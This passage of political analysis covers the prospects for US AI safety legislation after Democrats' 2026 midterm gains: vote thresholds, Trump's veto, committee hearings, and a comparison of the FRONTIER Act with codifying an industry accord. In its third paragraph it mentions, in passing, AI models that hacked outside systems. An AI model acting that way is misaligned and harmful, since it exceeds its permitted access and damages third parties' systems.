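Democrats would need more Republican votes than Hashim expected. When he wrote, they seemed likely to hold 56 Senate seats and would have needed four Republicans to reach 60 votes. With the 54 seats they had by November 6, they would need six. To override a presidential veto, they would need 13 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

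Hashim expected the defeat to make Republicans more willing to oppose Trump. That is plausible for senators who blame him for the losses. But the Republicans who lost were mostly from competitive states and districts, and many of those who remain are more threatened by a primary challenger than by a Democrat. Trump's opinion may matter more to them than the national result. However, Republican voters also support AI safety rules in most polls, so a primary challenger could have trouble attacking a senator for backing those rules.

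Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, pointed out that any law would also need Trump's signature unless Congress overrode his veto. Hashim thought Trump might sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier, because he hates losing and might replace the advisers whose guidance had led to his defeat. By late November, Trump had changed his tone on guardrails with China but had not endorsed any domestic bill.

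Democrats can do some things without him, because a majority controls the committees. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI in the new Congress. Executives would have to testify under oath about what they knew before their models hacked outside systems. Hearings could supply some of what Culpepper and Lee think a scandal needs, particularly clear information that someone is being harmed. They could also make AI more important to voters, which would reverse the order of events that the low-salience argument assumes.

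Republicans who want to recover on the issue have an easier option than the FRONTIER Act. Spicer proposes writing the accord into law, which would make internal controls, outside auditors and board committees compulsory. The party could then tell voters that it had regulated AI. But an auditor who reports to a company's board can't stop a release, and the accord's main promises don't include the government testing that Hashim expects Democrats to demand. Voters who rarely think about AI would have trouble telling the two laws apart, so legislators, companies and groups that follow the issue closely would largely make the choice.
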